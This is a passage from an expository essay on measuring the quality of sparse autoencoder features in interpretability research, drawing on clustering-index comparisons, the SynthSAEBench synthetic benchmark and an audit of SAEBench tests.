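A high reconstruction error still matters. A dictionary with only "red" and "blue" has two correct and readable features for the coloured shapes, but it can't explain anything the network does with shape. Whatever the reconstruction leaves out may affect the model's behaviour, and studying the features won't reveal how. In their experiments on first letters, Chanin and colleagues added the SAE's error back to its reconstruction so that the model's output wouldn't change. This is a sensible precaution when testing single features, but it means that the model still relies on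 something the features don't explain.

Some methods also improve features without raising reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan's L1 penalty, for example, made GPT-2's most important features far more reproducible with almost no change in error.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, report a similar result for readability. They trained TopK SAEs on three image models and added one of two penalties. The first discourages activity in features that TopK is about to discard for a given image, which ordinary training leaves unchecked. The second discourages codes that spread their activity over many features, by penalising the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. On one of their two sets of photographs, with 64 active features, the averages over three seeds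 were:

| Image model | Measure | No penalty | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Explained variance | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.767 |
| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2 | Explained variance | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| ViT | Explained variance | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.720 |
| ViT | Monosemanticity | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

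Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to raise monosemanticity as much as possible while matching the baseline's reconstruction, so the similar reconstruction values in the table are partly by design. But they found such a strength in nearly every setting, which wouldn't be possible if raising monosemanticity always worsened reconstruction.

It is unclear whether the new features are more correct. The monosemanticity score, like the silhouette, is higher for compact groups of images, so a feature for "red square" would score higher than one for "red". The team also found that the new features responded more consistently to a single category of object, but narrower features would do this even if they were no more correct.

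### Which conflicts come from the objective

If the correct dictionary has a higher loss than a wrong one, better training makes the features worse. This happens when a sparsity penalty causes absorption because one feature implies another, or when a width or L0 that is too small causes correlated features to mix. More data and more seeds don't help with either problem. Increasing the width or L0 can prevent mixing, but absorption can occur even at the correct width, so avoiding it requires a different objective.

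Other failures depend on how training proceeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one toy SAE while raising its L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11, and it kept many wrong features. Another, whose L0 they lowered from 20 to 11, learned the right ones. Both runs ended with the same objective, so the difference came from how L0 changed during training. They also found that the training method they used for JumpReLU SAEs settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

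Korznikov and colleagues' results with equally common features probably belong here as well. Their features were independent, so the SAEs had no correlations to exploit, and TopK succeeded with the same squared error and average L0. The rare features in their other dataset are harder to classify. Recovering them should lower the error, but by so little that training may hardly respond. Choi and colleagues' ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a search for the best coefficients, recovered most directions even when frequencies were very uneven, so at least part of the failure on rare features also seems to come from the training method.

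On synthetic data, researchers can separate the two causes by starting an SAE at the correct dictionary and continuing to train it. If the features drift while the loss falls, the cause is the objective. If they stay, but SAEs with random starting weights don't find them, the cause is the training method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran this test on their five-feature data at an L0 of 1.8, and the features drifted.

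## Can data with known features show which measures to trust?

Researchers can also use data with known features to test the measures themselves. If a score ranks dictionaries correctly on such data, they have some reason to rely on it when the true features are unknown. Statisticians have tested clustering indices this way since at least the 1980s, and their experience gives some idea of how far to trust such results.

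### Contests between clustering indices

Milligan and Cooper (1985), in *An Examination of Procedures for Determining the Number of Clusters*, compared 30 procedures on 108 artificial datasets, each containing two to five groups that didn't overlap. They ran four hierarchical clustering methods on each dataset and counted how often each procedure picked the true number of groups. Picking the right number should have been easy, because the clustering methods recovered the groups very well when stopped there. Several procedures did fairly well, and the Calinski-Harabasz index did best, but others did poorly. Milligan and Cooper advised researchers to use one of the better procedures, but warned that the results might depend on the data.

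The true K doesn't always give the best clustering, so in *An extensive comparative study of cluster validity indices*, Arbelaitz, Gurrutxaga and colleagues (2013) clustered each dataset with many values of K and counted an index as successful if it picked the clustering most similar to the true groups, whatever its K. They tested 30 indices on 720 artificial datasets, which varied in the number of clusters, the number of dimensions, overlap, density and noise. With three clustering algorithms and three measures of similarity, each index had 6,480 trials.

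The silhouette was the only index to succeed in more than half of the trials. Calinski-Harabasz and a variant of Davies-Bouldin succeeded in more than 45%. On average, the indices succeeded in 52.9% of trials when the clusters were well separated but only 17.6% when they overlapped. The average was 50.2% with two clusters and 24.8% with eight. Adding 10% random points cut the average success rate to about a third.

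The best index also changed with the conditions. Calinski-Harabasz was best on data without noise, which were closest to Milligan and Cooper's, while the silhouette did about equally well with and without noise. Calinski-Harabasz was also best when k-means had produced the clusterings, probably because the index and k-means both rely on squared distances to cluster centres. The silhouette was best for the two hierarchical algorithms, and a lesser-known index called COP was best on data with eight clusters.

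On 20 real datasets with class labels, the silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz indices fell in the ranking, and an index that had ranked seventh on the artificial data came first. Significance tests on the artificial results found no significant differences among the top indices, a group of about ten.

### Simulations that share an index's assumptions

Arbelaitz and colleagues varied the density of their clusters but not the shape, since they drew every cluster from a round normal distribution. Their comparison therefore didn't test how indices that reward compact, round groups perform on long or curved ones. On the two parallel rows of points from an earlier example, the silhouette score is higher when both rows are cut in half than when each row is kept whole. Including many such datasets could have changed which index ranked first.

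Simpson and colleagues built a much larger collection of 16,177 datasets to compare 26 indices. Some of these indices define clusters as dense regions separated by sparse ones, so they should cope better with irregular shapes. But the new datasets again contain only roughly round clusters, so they do little to test that advantage. Simpson and colleagues argue that their generated data match the idea of a cluster behind most of the indices, and that anyone who uses such an index has already accepted that idea. Their comparison can therefore show which index best identifies roughly round clusters, but an analyst still has to decide whether to expect such clusters in the data.

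How researchers compare the measures also matters. On one dataset, the true clustering scored best on both the silhouette and the Dunn index. But across all the candidate clusterings, the silhouette had a correlation of 0.77 with similarity to the truth, and the Dunn index only 0.04. If the algorithm hadn't found the true clustering, choosing by the silhouette would have led to one with a similarity of almost 0.9, and choosing by the Dunn index to one below 0.6.

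A high correlation can also be misleading. On another dataset, the Ratkowsky-Lance index had a correlation of 0.93 with similarity to the true clustering, although it changed steadily with the number of clusters and had no peak at the correct number. Most of the candidate clusterings had too many clusters, so any index that gave better scores to those with fewer clusters would have had a high correlation.

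### A large synthetic dictionary

SAE researchers have long used synthetic data, but usually with a handful of features and a different design in each paper. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a standard dataset with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation vector in three steps:

1. Decide which features are active. The most common feature is active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Weak random correlations make some features more likely to occur together.
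2. Apply a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time.
3. Give each active feature a random strength, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results and a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The feature directions are random, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

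They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features on these data, because they believe that SAEs for language models are also too narrow to hold every true feature. They then compute two scores. The first matches learned directions one to one with true directions and averages the cosines, as PW-MCC does for two runs. The second treats each learned feature as a detector for its closest true feature and computes

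F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the learned feature's activations on which the true feature is active, and R (recall) is the share of the true feature's activations that the learned one catches. A feature that catches 80% of cases and is right 98% of the time has an F1 of 0.88.

### Good features with poor reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both directions and detection, despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs), which Choi and colleagues also found to be bad at recovering directions, had the best explained variance but scored poorly on directions and detection. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between and nearly equal.

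No type of SAE came close to recovering all the features. The best F1 was about 0.88, whereas logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect the features much more accurately than any of the SAEs did. A higher L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so changing L0 alone wasn't enough to match the logistic regression.

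To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the true features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, even though they recovered the true features less well.

In a low-dimensional space, a large dictionary always contains some direction close to the part of the input not yet explained. I estimate roughly that 25 successive choices from 4,096 random directions would capture about half the variance or more in 256 dimensions, but less than a fifth in 1,536. Matching pursuit can use this because each choice corrects for the previous ones, whereas an ordinary encoder computes all its coefficients at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, and suggest it may be why more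 powerful encoders have rarely improved on simple ones.

The ranking was mostly the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the hierarchy. But when the strength of each feature varied widely between inputs, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered directions best, which the researchers can't explain. As with the clustering indices, the winner depends partly on the simulation's settings, and nobody knows which settings fit a language model.

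### An audit of the tests used on real models

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the tests in *SAEBench* using these synthetic data as well as real SAEs. The audit covers five of the original tests and a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks instead of five datasets.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of these repeats for a researcher to be 95% confident that the difference is real. Chanin also followed four SAEs through training, and measured how well three of the tests tracked the recovery of known directions across 35 synthetic SAEs. Finally, Chanin shuffled the directions among the features while keeping the encoder the same.

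| Test | Score | Smallest reliable gap | Trend during training | Correlation with recovery | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks | 0.80 | 0.008 | Rises | 0.49 to 0.87 | None |
| Fact editing | 0.71 | 0.004 | Rises | Not tested | 0.70 to 0.29 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.016 | Rises | Not tested | None |
| Bias removal, 10 features | 0.17 | 0.031 | Falls for two SAEs | 0.65 | 0.21 to 0 |
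| Selective removal, 10 features | 0.03 | 0.04 | Rises | −0.03 | 0.05 to 0 |

(The shuffling check used a different SAE and fewer tasks, so its starting scores differ. The correlations for sparse probing come from a synthetic version of the test with 16 features per classifier.)

Gadgil and colleagues used two removal tests on their ensembles, bias removal and selective removal. Both tests worked less well when set to remove many features. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on. On the synthetic SAEs, the correlation between bias removal and recovery fell from 0.65 with 10 features removed to −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary, made of the true directions and their exact activations, scored lower on bias removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

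The fall in scores during training is weaker evidence than the other results, because training doesn't always improve features. The four SAEs had an L0 of 50 or 100, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had earlier put the right L0 for that layer at 200 to 250. When L0 is too low, training can mix features more, and scores on a good test should then fall. But a low L0 can't explain why a perfect dictionary scored worse than trained ones.

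### What the most reliable test misses

Chanin found sparse probing on 113 tasks to be the most reliable of the tests. Its scores hardly vary between repeats, and they separated the four SAEs well throughout training. However, it uses only the features' activations, so its score stays the same when the directions are shuffled and every feature has the wrong one. The automated interpretability score does not change either. The three tests that change or remove features all detected the shuffling. Without them, a researcher could not check whether each direction belongs to its feature.

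Sparse probing scores also saturate early. When classifiers could use 16 features from each synthetic SAE, they detected single true features with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a poor SAE but is less useful for ranking good ones.

The correlations with recovery may also be inflated, for the same reason as the Ratkowsky-Lance index's high correlation. The 35 SAEs combine five types with seven values of L0, and the recovery of directions mostly rose or levelled off as L0 increased. Any score that rises with L0 would therefore correlate with recovery here. A comparison at fixed settings would be more convincing, as it would be for Choi and colleagues' correlation between agreement and recovery.

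In one of Chanin's extra experiments, where the true features were active half as often, recovery no longer rose steadily with L0, and its correlation with sparse probing dropped to zero. Chanin attributes the drop to the shape of the recovery curve and doesn't count it as a failure of sparse probing. But a test that tracked recovery should follow the curve whatever its shape, so the result gives some reason for concern. The drop could also be due to chance, since the experiment had only five trained SAEs. The same limit applies to bias removal, whose correlation with recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the data.

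### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare a new SAE with a slightly different one, so Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Training each version with three seeds made it possible to divide the variation in every score into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during training.

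The audit tracked 34 scores, counting different settings of the same test separately. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of them, a share that would almost never occur by chance. Four of the seven were basic training statistics, such as explained variance and the share of live features. The other three were fact editing and sparse probing with one or five features, where the version accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. For nine scores, including bias removal with 10 features, each seed had a different winner. This alone isn't remarkable, since it would happen more than a third of the time with a score that carried no information, but it shows that a researcher with one seed per version risks picking a winner that would change with another seed.

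The scores that separated the versions most clearly ranked different versions first. For every seed, the version with one nested dictionary per step scored best on explained variance, while the version with two scored best on sparse probing with five features. Consistency across seeds therefore doesn't settle which score to follow. For the real SAEs, nobody knows the true features, so the audit can't show which version was better.

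The scores ranked very different SAEs in moderately similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44, but for the four similar SAEs the average was only 0.08. Small improvements on a single test with a single seed are therefore weak evidence of better features.

### Does the simulation assume what it should test?

Critics of SAEs doubt that networks represent concepts as sparse sums of single directions. *SynthSAEBench* builds this assumption into its data, so success there can't show that the assumption is true of real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the benchmark is a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails on data that fit its assumptions exactly has little hope of working on a real model, where they may not hold. They add that people often blame the single-direction assumption for SAEs' poor results on language models, but SAEs also do poorly when that assumption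 is true.

The reply is persuasive about the cause of failure, and smaller tests support it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on sparse sums of 256 known directions, and none recovered the whole dictionary, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. But such data may not always be easier than real activations. A real model might have less overlap between features or a less strict hierarchy, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know the right values for these settings. The narrow width also encourages hedging, which they regard as part of the problem to solve because they expect the same mismatch in language models.

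The same reasoning applies only partly to measures. A measure that scores a perfect dictionary below a flawed one, as bias removal did, is hard to defend on any data. But passing may only show that a measure shares the simulation's assumptions, as the silhouette does on round clusters. Even the recovery score assumes that every concept has one correct direction, so if a concept forms a curve, only one of its valid descriptions would count as correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to build versions of the simulation with curved features but expect them to be hard to score.

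### Checks on real networks

Several results on the synthetic data match earlier ones on language models. For example, logistic regression outperforms SAE features, and Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs show the same contrast. These matches make the simulation more credible, but they depend on the measures under examination, including the two removal tests that the audit rejects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also knew the language-model results before they published the benchmark. A prediction made on synthetic data and then tested on a language model would be stronger evidence. They came closer to this in their earlier work on the cosines between decoder directions, where they developed the measure on toy data and then compared it with probing on real models.

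Researchers can also test measures on networks whose contents are partly known. Chanin mentions earlier work on models trained to play Othello and chess, where the state of the board is known at every move. Researchers could train many SAEs on such a model, rank them by how well their features recover the board, and see which of the usual tests give the same ranking. The activations would come from a trained network, so the experimenter wouldn't choose how the features overlap or how often they occur together, as happens with synthetic activations.

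The labels come from the board, though, and may not match the features the network uses. A model might represent a square as holding the current player's piece instead of a black one, and a correct dictionary would then do badly on labels for black and white. Clustering researchers have the same problem with class labels on real data. Researchers can reduce the risk by describing the board in several ways and changing the activations to check which descriptions the network uses to choose its moves.
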